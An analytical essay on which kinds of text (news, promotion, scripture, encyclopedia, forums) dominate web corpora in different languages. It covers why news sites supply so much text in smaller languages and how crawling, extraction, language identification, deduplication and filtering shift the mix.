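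Classifier error is unlikely to explain differences this large. In tests, X-GENRE scored 89 for Croatian, 91 for Macedonian and 94 for Slovenian. Bosnian and Croatian are similar enough for their speakers to understand each other, so it is hard to see why a classifier would mistakenly find twice as much news in one of them.

In the same corpora, forum texts, which give some evidence of everyday language, make up 10 to 13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian corpora and under 5% of the three corpora with the most news. The Macedonian corpus has at least 14 news texts for every forum text, compared with about three in the Slovenian corpus.

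The site counts are more informative for the smallest languages. FineWeb2 has 1,868 language-script pairs, each being one language in one writing system. In 1,320 of them, or 71%, over half the documents come from the Bible and Wikipedia sites on the list. Bible sites account for most of this.

That figure is a count of languages, and most of these corpora are tiny. Only 474 pairs have more than 1,000 documents, so at least 846 of the 1,320 Bible and Wikipedia corpora have 1,000 or fewer. Penedo and colleagues also note that the Bible is often the only clean text available for training a language identifier. An identifier trained on little else may miss other pages in the language, so part of the Bible's share could result from how the corpus was built.

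HPLT 3.0 covers fewer small languages but has the same kinds of corpora. About 25 of its corpora, most often in African languages, get more than half their documents from Bible sites. The share is 98% for Chokwe and Kamba, 93% for Sango and 90% for Tumbuka, and it rounds to 100% for Bemba. Wikipedia supplies 85% of the documents in Santali, a language of India, and 76% in Ligurian, which is spoken around Genoa. Only seven corpora get at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia.

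### A three-part pattern and its exceptions

These results suggest that the main kind of web text in a language varies with how much web text the language has. Commerce and information lead in the languages with the most text, news in those in the middle, and scripture and encyclopedia articles in those with the least. The seven European languages in the table above fit this pattern. English does too, with descriptions of things or people making up 33% of a random sample of its HPLT 3.0 documents.

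Corpus size is a weak predictor of which kinds of text dominate, though. Persian has more documents than Czech in HPLT 3.0 (124 million against 107 million), but its most common main class is narrative. Bengali has more documents than Slovenian in FineWeb2 (15 million against 12 million), yet 77% of its HPLT documents are narrative, while news makes up at most 40% of Slovenian texts in CLASSLA-web 2.0. The two percentages come from different label schemes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. National income, discussed in the next section, may be a better predictor.

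Some languages don't fit these groups. Interactive discussion makes up 20% of Yiddish documents, an unusually high share, though one or two busy forums could produce it in a small corpus. In Sanskrit, 34% of documents are religious blogs or sermons and 31% come from Wikipedia. This mix resembles the scripture and encyclopedia group, but a list of Bible sites would miss most of the religious documents.

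Esperanto is an exception too. The classifier labels 50% of its documents as encyclopedia articles, and site counting finds that 40% come from Wikipedia. The two methods are unrelated, so their close agreement suggests that both work well. The ten-point difference could come from copies of Wikipedia on other sites, other encyclopedias or classifier errors.

The line between the second and third groups is blurred because the evidence for the first two comes mainly from register labels and the evidence for the third from site counts. A classifier could reasonably label the many Bible chapters that tell stories as narrative. A very high narrative share in a small language might therefore come from news, scripture or both, and checking the largest sites would usually show which. The three-part pattern is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar language, but it does not replace measuring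 that language's corpus.

### News as a register and news as a subject

A news share also depends on whether "news" means a register or a subject area. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined seven public Arabic web corpora and removed near-copies, leaving 178.9 million documents. A subject classifier reportedly assigns 14.1% of this corpus, AraMix, to News. By this measure, Arabic web text appears to contain far less news than Macedonian web text, which has a news share of over 70%.

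The figures measure different things. A register classifier should label a football report as a news or sports report because of how it is written. A subject classifier is likely to put the same report under Sport and a report on interest rates under Finance, leaving only reports that fit no other subject under News.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also labelled the subject of each news text in CLASSLA-web 2.0, which gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Five subjects (sport, politics, business, culture and human interest) cover about 60% of the news in each corpus. If a subject classifier put all the texts on those subjects under other labels, only about 40% of the news would still be labelled News. In a corpus that is 70% news by register, the News share would then fall to about 28%, with no change to the documents themselves.

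The low Arabic figure of 14.1% is therefore compatible with a large share of news reports, though it doesn't prove there is one. Someone would have to run a register classifier on AraMix to find out. The figure also shouldn't go into a table beside register shares from other languages.

### Correcting a share for classifier error

Even with the right labels, a classifier misses some news and labels some other text as news. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the share. Let *p* be the true news share, *r* the proportion of news that the classifier finds, and *f* the proportion of other text that it wrongly labels as news. Then:

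observed share = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the news documents in a corpus, mislabels 10% of the other documents as news, and reports a news share of 70%. The corrected share is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, 750 would be news and 250 would not. The classifier would label 675 of the news documents and 25 of the others as news, for a total of 700, or 70%.

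With the same error rates, an observed share of 25% becomes about 19% after correction. The correction raises the high share and lowers the low one, so the true difference between the two corpora is 56 points rather than the observed 45, and errors of this kind make languages look more alike than they are.

The 90% and 10% are invented, and a published F1 can't be used in their place because F1 depends on the mix of text as well as on the classifier. The same classifier would have an F1 for news of 93 in the corpus with 75% news and 82 in a corpus with 25% news. This could partly explain why Urdu and Hindi score so well.

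The error rates have to come from documents that people have labelled, preferably a random sample of the same corpus. If a speaker labels 300 documents and finds 225 news reports and 75 other texts, the 75 are too few to measure *f* precisely. When the measured value is about 10%, the true value could be from 5 to 20%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected share between 71 and 76%, and the uncertainty in *r* widens the range further.

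With a sample like this, it is simpler to use the speaker's own count, which is 75%, give or take five points. The formula is more useful when the error rates come from a different corpus, but using it then means assuming that the rates are the same in both, and they may not be. Blogs are easier to mistake for news than shop pages are, so *f* will probably be higher in a corpus where the non-news text is mostly blogs.

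The false-positive rate *f* matters far more for rare registers. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of real discussions and labels 2% of a corpus as discussion. If it mislabels 0.5% of other documents as discussion, the true share is about 2.5%. If it mislabels 2% of them, the true share is zero and every document labelled as discussion is an error. A sample of 200 other documents would contain about one error in the first case and four in the second, too small a difference to distinguish the two cases reliably.

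Reading documents that already have the label is more efficient. If 150 out of 200 such documents are real discussions, the labels are right 75% of the time, and the true share is 2% × 0.75 / 0.60 = 2.5%. The least reliable figure is then the 60%, the share of real discussions that receive the label, because a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about 25 real discussions from which to estimate it.

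## Why news sites supply so much of the text in many languages

News can make up a large share of a language's web text either because its speakers publish a lot of news or because they publish little else on the open web. In the South Slavic languages, where the evidence is best, the second reason matters more. The South Slavic webs with the highest news shares have about as much news per person as Slovenia's, but far less other text.

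### Income and news in seven countries

Ljubešić and Kuzman (2024), in *CLASSLA-web*, compared the registers of seven South Slavic national webs with the wealth of each country. They used version 1.0 of the CLASSLA-web corpora, crawled in 2021 and 2022. News made up 28% of Slovenian texts and about two-thirds of Bosnian, Montenegrin and Macedonian ones. Promotional text made up 23% in Slovenian and 5 to 8% in the other three. They then correlated each register's share with gross domestic product per head, adjusted for price levels, and reported the five correlations that were statistically significant:

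| Register | Correlation with income per head |
|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.94 |
| Opinion | 0.87 |
| Information | 0.86 |
| Legal | 0.86 |
| News | −0.90 |

The shares of news and promotion had a correlation of −0.97 with each other.

Correlations this strong are rare in social data, but seven countries is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval around −0.90 runs from about −0.46 to −0.99, so the true relationship could be moderate. In *Comparable CLASSLA web corpora of South Slavic languages*, Ljubešić and Kuzman (2023) tested eight registers, and the result for news (*p* = 0.006) is only just under the usual 0.05 threshold after a correction for eight tests. They also tested the idea on the same data they had drawn it from. They describe noticing the contrast between news and promotion in a chart, guessing that promotion reflects economic activity, and then calculating the correlations.

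Ljubešić and Kuzman also did not control for factors other than income, and they say that their hypothesis is very preliminary and ignores other possible factors. Promotion is most common in the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian webs, and Slovenia, Croatia and Bulgaria are the only three of the seven countries in the European Union, so membership separates the seven about as well as income does. Bosnian and Montenegrin shoppers can also read Croatian and Serbian shop pages, so local sellers face competition unrelated to income.

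The −0.97 is partly arithmetic. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a web with more news must have a smaller share of something else, even if it has just as many shop pages. With news excluded, promotion makes up about 32% of the remaining texts in the Slovenian corpus and roughly 15 to 24% in the three news-heavy corpora. Promotion is therefore scarcer in those three corpora, though by less than the raw shares suggest.

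Counting texts per person is more revealing still. The table combines the published corpus sizes and news shares with rounded population figures:

| Corpus | Texts, millions | News texts, millions | Population, millions | News texts per person | Other texts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 4.06 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Bosnian | 1.99 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Macedonian | 1.48 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
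| Montenegrin | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The four countries have similar amounts of news per person, but Slovenia has five to seven times as much other text. These figures are rough, and the crawler may have covered some countries' sites more thoroughly than others, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The gap suggests that news makes up a large share of the text in some languages because they have little other text.

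The 2024 crawl by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found the same split, with news above 70% in the same three corpora, although about four-fifths of the texts were new. The pattern is therefore stable, but a second crawl of the same seven countries isn't independent evidence for the income hypothesis. It also fits poorly with one version of that hypothesis, in which Ljubešić and Kuzman suggest that promotional text increasingly replaces news as a country grows richer. All seven economies grew between the crawls, yet the news share rose in Slovenian and in the three news-heavy corpora. Two or three years may be too short for the effect to show, and the team removed many more machine-generated sites the second time, which could have raised the news share by itself.

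A region's wealth leads to commercial text in a local language only if people use that language for business. Lombardy and Liguria, in northern Italy, are prosperous, but people there do business in Italian. Wikipedia supplies most of the Ligurian documents in HPLT 3.0, and much of the supposed Lombard text on the web is in other languages.

### Daily output and open archives

A newsroom that posts 20 stories a day has 73,000 pages after ten years. A dentist's website may have ten, and the dentist rarely adds another. A few news sites that keep their old stories online without a paywall can have more pages than thousands of small business sites combined.

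News pages also tend to stay up. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the websites of state and public media. In the English part, they found 79 million pages at 21 million different addresses, so crawlers had collected the average page almost four times over the years.

News can dominate a language's web text even when there is little text in total. *Infini-News* (2026) provides access to 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news crawl, published between August 2016 and April 2026. The largest languages have millions of articles a month. The smallest have between a ten-thousandth and a millionth as many, or from one article to perhaps a thousand, and their numbers fluctuate from month to month. In a language of that size, one newsroom opening, closing or redesigning its website can change the whole supply.

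### Who pays for news in a small language

Advertising rarely supports a newsroom whose readers are few or poor, but governments often have other reasons to pay for one. They may want to serve a minority, promote a national language or reach people in another country. Li and colleagues matched the web addresses of 1,183 state and public media outlets against FineWeb2. They labelled the outlets as editorially independent or controlled, and counted Voice of America and the other US-funded broadcasters as controlled after their rating changed in 2025.

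| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state and public media | Independent outlets' part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 2% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 97% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 100% |
| Pashto | 640,000 | 5.9% | 69% |
| Swahili | 1.21 million | 4.7% | 93% |
| Somali | 1.07 million | 1.9% | 36% |
| Malayalam | 3.32 million | 0.0% | |

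In English FineWeb, the share is between 0.2 and 0.6% in every crawl.

State and public media supply about 40,000 of the Hausa pages in FineWeb2. Most of these must come from abroad, because Nigeria's state media, which Li and colleagues class as controlled, have only 323 pages in the dataset across all languages. The BBC and Deutsche Welle, the British and German public broadcasters, run Hausa services. Swahili looks similar, with about 57,000 pages from state and public media but only about 2,500 non-English pages from the state media of Kenya and Tanzania combined.

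These shares are probably too low. Broadcasters often put each language service on its own website, and for several broadcasters the address list seems to include only the main or English site. Li and colleagues found almost no state media pages in Tatar or Bashkir, two related languages of Russia. Yet *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) describes a Bashkir corpus in which 10.5% of documents come from azatliq.org, the site of the Tatar-Bashkir service of the US-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL).

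National broadcasters can be as important a source of text as foreign ones. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) presents a corpus of Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three minority languages of Vietnam. Two websites of Voice of Vietnam, the national radio broadcaster, supply 82% of the corpus, and provincial newspapers supply most of the rest. The corpus shows where its builders could find text, but they chose the sources, so it is not a random sample of the web in these languages.

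Broadcasters, however, can't explain the pattern in every language. Nepali, Malayalam, Bengali and Kannada have very high shares of narrative text, much of it probably news, yet state and public media supply no more than 0.4% of the FineWeb2 pages in each language. The same media supply 1.5% of the Polish pages, although narrative text is far less common in Polish. Even if the true broadcaster shares were several times higher, other publishers would have to be producing most of the news in the four South Asian languages.

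### Business in another language

People often write in a different language at work from the one they speak at home. A Kenyan software company that wants customers in Lagos and London will write its website in English. Scientists and programmers mostly publish in English even in rich countries. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites a survey in which only 38 of the world's more than 7,000 languages each accounted for over 0.1% of web content.

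Even governments do this. The state media of several African countries appear in the two FineWeb corpora almost entirely in English:

| Country | English pages | Pages in all other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 508,000 | 12 |
| Ghana | 386,000 | 0 |
| Uganda | 293,000 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 282,000 | 323 |
| Kenya | 210,000 | 1,773 |

The English column includes repeat copies of pages from different crawls, and the address list may be missing some local-language sites. But correcting for both would hardly close gaps of a hundred to one or more. If a state broadcaster writes mostly in English, private companies have even less reason to write in Shona or Luganda.

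Search engines may make this worse. In Search Engine Land's *The web is multilingual*, Olya Ianovskaia, a search consultant, reports that Google often answers her Belarusian searches with Russian pages. If that is common, a Belarusian shop gains little from a page in Belarusian. But this is one person's experience, and no measurement supports it.

When speakers of a language also read a dominant second language, there are fewer manuals, product descriptions and pages of expert advice online in their own language, but the amount of news falls less. People who read English at work may still want to follow local politics in their own language, and a publisher can win readers by covering them in that language.

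### Conversation out of a crawler's reach

The everyday register is missing for a different reason. People chat in their own language, but they do it aloud or in places a web crawler can't read. WhatsApp encrypts messages so only the participants can read them, and Facebook hides most posts from visitors without an account. Outsiders can't count these messages by language, so the amount of missing conversation is unknown.

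The words missing from a large Pashto corpus provide indirect evidence. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) combines seven existing datasets with text from 32 websites into a corpus of 1.25 billion words. Rahman checked its vocabulary against a separate collection of 34,400 Pashto social media posts and found that 3,651 of the words in the posts never occurred in the corpus. The missing words included colloquialisms, informal verb forms and variant spellings.

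The *GlotSparse Corpus* from CIS LMU, a language-processing centre in Munich, gathers text in ten small languages, mostly from news sites. For Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, it uses tweets instead. Twitter did not recognise Gilaki as a language, so the researchers couldn't search for Gilaki tweets there. They got the text only because Gilaki speakers ran a public Telegram channel where they reposted tweets by hand.

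Open forums are the main exception. In CLASSLA-web 2.0, they supply a much larger share of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts than of the texts in the three corpora with the most news. Perhaps more people in Bulgaria, Serbia and Slovenia regularly used forums before social networks arrived, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Some spoken varieties also lack a settled spelling. Their speakers may write the same word in several ways, or switch to the standard language when they write something public. FineWeb2, for example, has about 62 million pages labelled as standard Arabic and 853,000 labelled as Egyptian Arabic, a ratio of 73 to one, although around 100 million people speak Egyptian Arabic every day. State media supply 4.5% of the "Egyptian" pages. Since news outlets normally write standard Arabic, some of those pages are probably mislabelled, and the real ratio may be higher.

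It is hard to say how much of this comes from spelling. Egyptians also learn to write standard Arabic at school and expect to see it in print, so a fixed spelling might not change much. People building datasets of a spoken variety may also end up with news. *Text Information Retrieval in Tetun* (2024) lists a dataset of 158,000 documents in Moroccan Arabic, all scraped from news websites.

### Pashto, Somali and Malayalam

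Pashto, Somali and Malayalam all have a large supply of news, but different publishers produce it.

For Pashto, most of it comes from foreign broadcasters. Rahman names these five among the major sources scraped for the corpus:

| Publisher | Documents | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Azadi Radio | 720,871 | RFE/RL, funded by the US Congress |
| Voice of America | 205,284 | US government |
| BBC Pashto | 51,736 | British public broadcaster |
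| Pajhwok Afghan News | 33,366 | Private Afghan news agency |
| Deutsche Welle | 33,027 | German public broadcaster |

Radio stations supply 36% of the corpus's documents but only 18% of its words, because their items are short. Twelve Afghan news sites supply another 6% of both. About half the documents come from general web crawls, which presumably contain many more pages from the same newsrooms. Rahman sought out news sites, so the corpus can't be used to estimate what share of the Pashto web is news. Its two largest archives belong to American broadcasters. Afghanistan is poor, and much Pakistani business is in Urdu or English, so neither country has produced enough commercial Pashto text to offset these archives.

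Somali fits the broadcaster explanation less well. State and public media supply about 20,000 of its million FineWeb2 pages. Nearly two-thirds of those come from controlled outlets, close to the 13,500 non-English pages that Li and colleagues attribute to Somalia's own state media. Voice of America's Somali site may be missing from the count, but most of the news probably comes from private sites such as Hiiraan Online and Caasimada Online. Somali has had an official spelling since 1972 and is the main language of its country, so spelling and English are unlikely to explain the lack of other text. A poor economy with few commercial websites explains it better and fits the South Slavic pattern.

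Private newspapers are the likely source of Malayalam news text. About 35 million people speak the language, mostly in the Indian state of Kerala, where literacy is high and large dailies such as *Malayala Manorama* and *Mathrubhumi* have long had readers in the millions. State media supply almost none of the pages, partly because Indian public broadcasters publish little on the web. Malayalam has less commercial text than would be expected from Kerala's income per head, which is high for an Indian state. The use of English in business and higher education is a better explanation for the amount of commercial text than income is. The register figures for Malayalam do not identify publishers, so a count of its largest sites would be a useful check.

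### Languages where news does not lead

The larger European languages have plenty of news too, but it makes up a smaller share of their web text because shops, companies and public bodies also write in them. German or Czech speakers can run a business entirely in their own language, and enough of them do so that promotional and informational pages outnumber news pages.

Some languages have no substantial newsroom. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) compares two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has about 40 times as much text, much of it news. Fongbe, a language of Benin, gets its web text mainly from jw.org, the site of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Hausa has far more speakers, which makes it more attractive to publishers. Religious organisations, however, translate to reach every community, whether or not it can support advertising. This helps explain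 why Bible sites supply most of the documents in many of the smallest corpora compiled by Penedo and colleagues.

In other languages, volunteers write much of the text. Wikipedia supplies 59% of the 71,567 documents in the Bashkir corpus, almost six times as many as the RFE/RL site. Bashkir has little commercial text because its speakers live mostly in Russia and can do business in Russian. But a few dedicated editors can write tens of thousands of encyclopedia articles. The percentages are shares of documents, not words, and the builders picked the corpus's 16 sources by hand.

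### Broadcaster cuts since 2025

American funding for news in languages other than English fell sharply in 2025. Voice of America was publishing in 49 languages when the government dismissed its contractors in March. Contractors made up most of the staff of its non-English services, according to Dawn's *Voice of America staff receives termination letters* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reports that about 85% of its parent agency's workforce lost their jobs. A federal judge ruled the dismantling illegal, as News4JAX reported, but Small Wars Journal (2026) put Voice of America's output in Pashto, Dari and Urdu at 5 hours a week, down from 222.

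Broadcast hours are not web pages, but the websites stopped as well. The Centre for Information Resilience's *US-funded local language media at risk of closure* found that the Pashto and Dari services published nothing new online after 16 March 2025. They stayed active on Facebook, where crawlers mostly can't follow. Other services have closed completely:

- Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service shut down in May 2025, according to JURIST's *Layoff notices served to hundreds of Voice of America and USAGM employees* (2025).
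- RFE/RL (2026) closed its Bulgarian, Romanian and North Macedonia services on 31 March 2026, along with Radio Mashaal, which broadcast in Pashto to Pakistan's tribal regions.

Africa Confidential's *Whitehall's soft power shrinks as the BBC cuts back again* (2026) describes plans for further cuts to the BBC's African services, which could affect its news in Hausa and Swahili.

The effect will depend on what other sources of text a language has. Bulgarian and Macedonian have many other newsrooms, so a corpus builder may hardly notice the closures. Pashto lost the second-largest publisher in Rahman's list, but the largest, Azadi Radio, kept publishing after the 2025 cuts and is not among the services RFE/RL closed. Uyghur could lose the most. Outlets labelled as controlled supply at least a tenth of its pages, but the label covers both Chinese state media and Radio Free Asia, so the American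 share is unknown.

None of this shows up in FineWeb2 yet, because the version that Li and colleagues searched ends in mid-2024. The news share will fall slowly in corpora that combine many years of crawls, because they will keep the old articles. A fresh crawl would show the change sooner, especially if a closed service's archive goes offline.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Publishers are also withdrawing text themselves. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may collect, and news sites use it to refuse AI companies' crawlers much more than most sites do. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a count in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Lawenda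 gives the figures as 60% of reputable sites and 9% of misinformation sites, counting only sites that have a robots.txt file.

Popular sites of every kind block AI crawlers more often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked OpenAI's main crawler, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The figures are much lower for ordinary websites. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

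Most builders of web corpora get their pages from Common Crawl, so pages from a site that blocks only OpenAI can still end up in a corpus. In Lawenda's study, only 18 to 53% of the sites that named AI crawlers in robots.txt also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Sites that do block it are missing from any list based on its crawls. Lawenda compared the Slovak list with a random sample of registered addresses and found that such lists miss about a third of the opt-outs.

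English corpora may already show the effect. Li and colleagues found that the number of pages from independent public media fell several-fold from 2024, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. They attribute the recent jump to publishers opting out of crawling, but they inferred this from page counts and did not check the robots.txt files. If they are right, blocking changes which outlets supply the news in training data as well as how much news it contains.

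Opt-outs could also raise news sites' share of the text. In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs come from default settings that a platform or hosting company chose for its customers, mainly the online shop platform Shoptet. Most Czech opt-outs only ask AI companies not to train on the text and still allow crawlers to collect it. Anyone who respected those requests when building a training set would lose some shop pages, from about 3% of Czech sites at most, and the news share would rise slightly unless Czech newspapers opted out as well.

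## How crawling and filtering change the mix

A corpus builder's software removes some registers more than others. Three invented Arabic pages illustrate this. The first is a 400-word newspaper article. The second is a forum thread with a 60-word opening post and eleven replies of about 15 words each. The third is a chat message reposted on a public page: *bokra 3andy shoghl, momken net2abel ba3do?* ("I have work tomorrow, can we meet afterwards?"). The writer typed Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that have no Latin letter. The article will probably reach the corpus. The thread may lose its replies or be left out entirely, and the message will almost certainly be left out.

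### Choosing sites

Crawlers can't collect every page, so they have to decide which sites to visit first. Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked sites by harmonic centrality. Every other site adds to a site's score 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the site being scored. A newspaper with direct links from 100 sites and two-link paths from another 400 scores 100 + 200 = 300. A forum with direct links from 5 sites and two-link paths from another 20 scores 5 + 10 = 15.

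The ranking helps to avoid spam. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, describe how they built HPLT 2.0. They read samples from old and new crawls and found that text from the newer Common Crawl snapshots was about half as likely to be unnatural as the rest. They think the ranking is probably the reason. The ranking should also favour newspapers, because many sites link to them, but how much this changes the mix of registers is a guess.

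The choice of archive also changes the mix. The Internet Archive supplied 82% of the raw data for HPLT 2.0 but only about 40% of the text, because its crawls contain a lot of multimedia. For Chinese and Persian, however, it supplied more text than Common Crawl. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues use their own crawler instead of either archive. It starts from national web addresses such as .si, which should make it more likely to include small local sites.

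### Text extraction

On a newspaper's site, readers' comments sit below the article, and extraction software often treats them as clutter, like menus and advertising. On a forum, the comments are the main text. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, ran 13 extraction programs on 1,497 pages of seven types and compared the extracted words with a checked reference text. These are the F1 scores of five of them:

| Program | Articles | Forums | Corpora that use it |
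|---|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 93 | 79 | |
| MinerU-HTML | 93 | 79 | |
| Resiliparse | 87 | 76 | DCLM and Dolma (both English) |
| Trafilatura | 92 | 58 | FineWeb, FineWeb2, HPLT |
| dom-smoothie | 90 | 52 | |

Trafilatura is almost as good as the best programs on articles but about 20 points worse on forums. According to Foley, forum posts often have the same labels in the page's code as readers' comments, so a program that deletes comments also deletes the thread. The test had only 113 forum pages, so differences of a few points mean little. Foley also wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, which probably inflates its score.

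*AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus built with MinerU-HTML, compares three of the programs on different pages with a different measure. On forums and question-and-answer pages, Trafilatura again scored 58 and MinerU-HTML 77, but Resiliparse scored only 53. Switching from Trafilatura to Resiliparse may therefore recover few additional threads. MinerU-HTML did well in both tests, but it is slow because it uses a small language model to separate a page's main text from clutter. In Foley's test, it took about 1.6 seconds a page on one GPU, which would be about 50 years for a billion pages.

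Extraction settings also affect which text is kept. Burchell and colleagues set Trafilatura to leave out comments and tables, and they preferred losing some documents to keeping clutter. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues retuned the settings but still favored clean text over complete text.

CLASSLA-web uses an older program, jusText. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its links and its share of very common words. Because it favors full sentences, it could easily remove a reply like "same here lol" as if it were a menu item. But forums make up 10 to 13% of three CLASSLA-web corpora, so many threads evidently survive.

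### Short texts and short lines

CLASSLA-web drops texts under 75 words and texts in which every paragraph is under 70 characters. HPLT 2.0 drops documents under 500 characters and documents that average fewer than five words per segment. The newspaper article and the complete 225-word thread pass all four rules. But if extraction has kept only the thread's 60-word opening post, the text is too short for either corpus.

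The chat message has six words and 42 characters, so it is far too short for both HPLT and CLASSLA-web. A page of 200 such messages would pass HPLT's rules, but CLASSLA-web would still drop it because every paragraph would be under 70 characters.

Fixed length minimums also affect languages unequally. HPLT requires at least 500 characters even in Chinese, where 500 characters make a much longer text than in English.

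To avoid applying English filtering thresholds to every language in FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare ways of adapting the thresholds. For one group of filtering rules, the best method was to set each threshold to reject 10% of a reference text. For another, it was to reject the same share of the reference text as the English threshold rejects in English. In both cases, the reference text was the language's Wikipedia, if it had one.

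Suppose that in 10% of a language's Wikipedia articles, fewer than 60% of the lines end in punctuation. The first method would set the threshold at 60% and drop every page below it. A newspaper article would pass easily, but a discussion thread with punctuation at the end of half its lines would be dropped, because the threshold is fitted to the language only as encyclopedia writers use it.

Alrashed and Orabona relaxed this kind of rule for Arabic. They accepted pages on which no line ends in punctuation, because informal Arabic web text often has none. They kept a stricter rule for languages in Latin script, so an informal Turkish thread could still fail it. They also required a minimum share of Arabic letters in Arabic documents, which excluded the romanised message.

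### Language identification

Slang and unusual spelling tend to lower the confidence of a language identifier trained mostly on edited text. HPLT 2.0 drops documents that score below 0.5. When Penedo and colleagues tested different cut-offs for FineWeb2, the best values were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, and even that lower cut-off removed almost 65% of the Swahili data. If an Arabic discussion thread scored 0.7 on both corpora's identifiers, HPLT 2.0 would keep it but FineWeb2 would probably drop it.

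For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues now convert text to lower case and remove punctuation, symbols and digits before passing it to the language identifier. This makes identification more robust to the non-standard spelling common on the web. For example, "SOOO good!!!" and "sooo good" become the same input. The romanised message may be harder to identify, though, because *3andy* becomes *andy* and *ba3do* becomes *bado*, and both lose the consonant written as 3.

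FineWeb2's language identifier has a separate label for Standard Arabic in Latin letters. Romanised pages that it recognises therefore go into a separate corpus, and a model trained only on the main Arabic corpus won't learn from them.

For smaller languages, Penedo and colleagues also compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. The team removed those documents unless the web address suggested they were in the right language. This made some corpora much purer, but it could also remove pages in informal spelling, which may contain none of the listed words.

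### Deduplication

Deduplication should remove more news than discussion, because newspapers reprint agency stories and forum threads are rarely copied word for word. But crawlers also collect the same page many times over the years, and they collect pages in some registers more often than others.

Suppose eight crawls each collect the same 1,000 encyclopedia articles. Together they also collect 4,000 different news reports, each of which appears in 1.5 crawls on average. Removing copies only within each crawl leaves 8,000 encyclopedia articles and 6,000 news reports, so news makes up 43% of the corpus. Removing copies across all the crawls leaves 1,000 articles and 4,000 reports, which raises the news share to 80%.

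Something similar may have happened in HPLT. The most frequent narrower classes changed from narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles in version 2.0 to news reports and descriptions meant to sell something in version 3.0. Oepen and colleagues think the change is likely due to global deduplication, which removes near-copies across all crawls.

The Wikipedia figures support them. More than 20 corpora in version 2.0 got at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, compared with seven in version 3.0. The evidence on blogs is thinner, although Burchell and colleagues did find a lot of repeated boilerplate from blogging platforms in version 2.0. Several other things also changed between the versions:

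| | HPLT 2.0 | HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of near-copies | Within each crawl | Across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese |
| Internet Archive data | 3.7 petabytes | 3.3 petabytes |
| Common Crawl data | 0.8 petabytes, mostly 2014 to 2022 | 3.9 petabytes, 2014 to 2025 |
| Text extraction | Trafilatura | Trafilatura with retuned settings |
| Language identification | Modified OpenLID | OpenLID-v2 with simplified input |
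| Register classifier | Original version | Updated and retrained |

Any of these changes could have affected the mix. The retrained classifier, for example, might label a page as news that the original would have called a blog. Running the new classifier on the old corpus would show how much of the shift comes from relabeling. Deduplication did not change for English, Russian and Chinese, so if the share of news grew just as much in those languages, deduplication is not the main cause.

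Some dataset builders partly reverse deduplication during training. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each document had, then repeated some documents up to ten times, a step they call rehydration. They repeated documents with a moderate number of copies the most. Unique documents and those with very many copies usually count once, because the filters had rejected a larger share of them. A news agency story with a handful of copies could therefore count ten times, while a unique forum thread counts once. Rehydration generally raises benchmark scores, but it could bring back some of the repeated news that deduplication removed.

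### Quality filters

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier that gave higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better educated or more urban areas. The ratings did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Because all the articles were school journalism, the test showed that the filter favored some writers over others within the same register.

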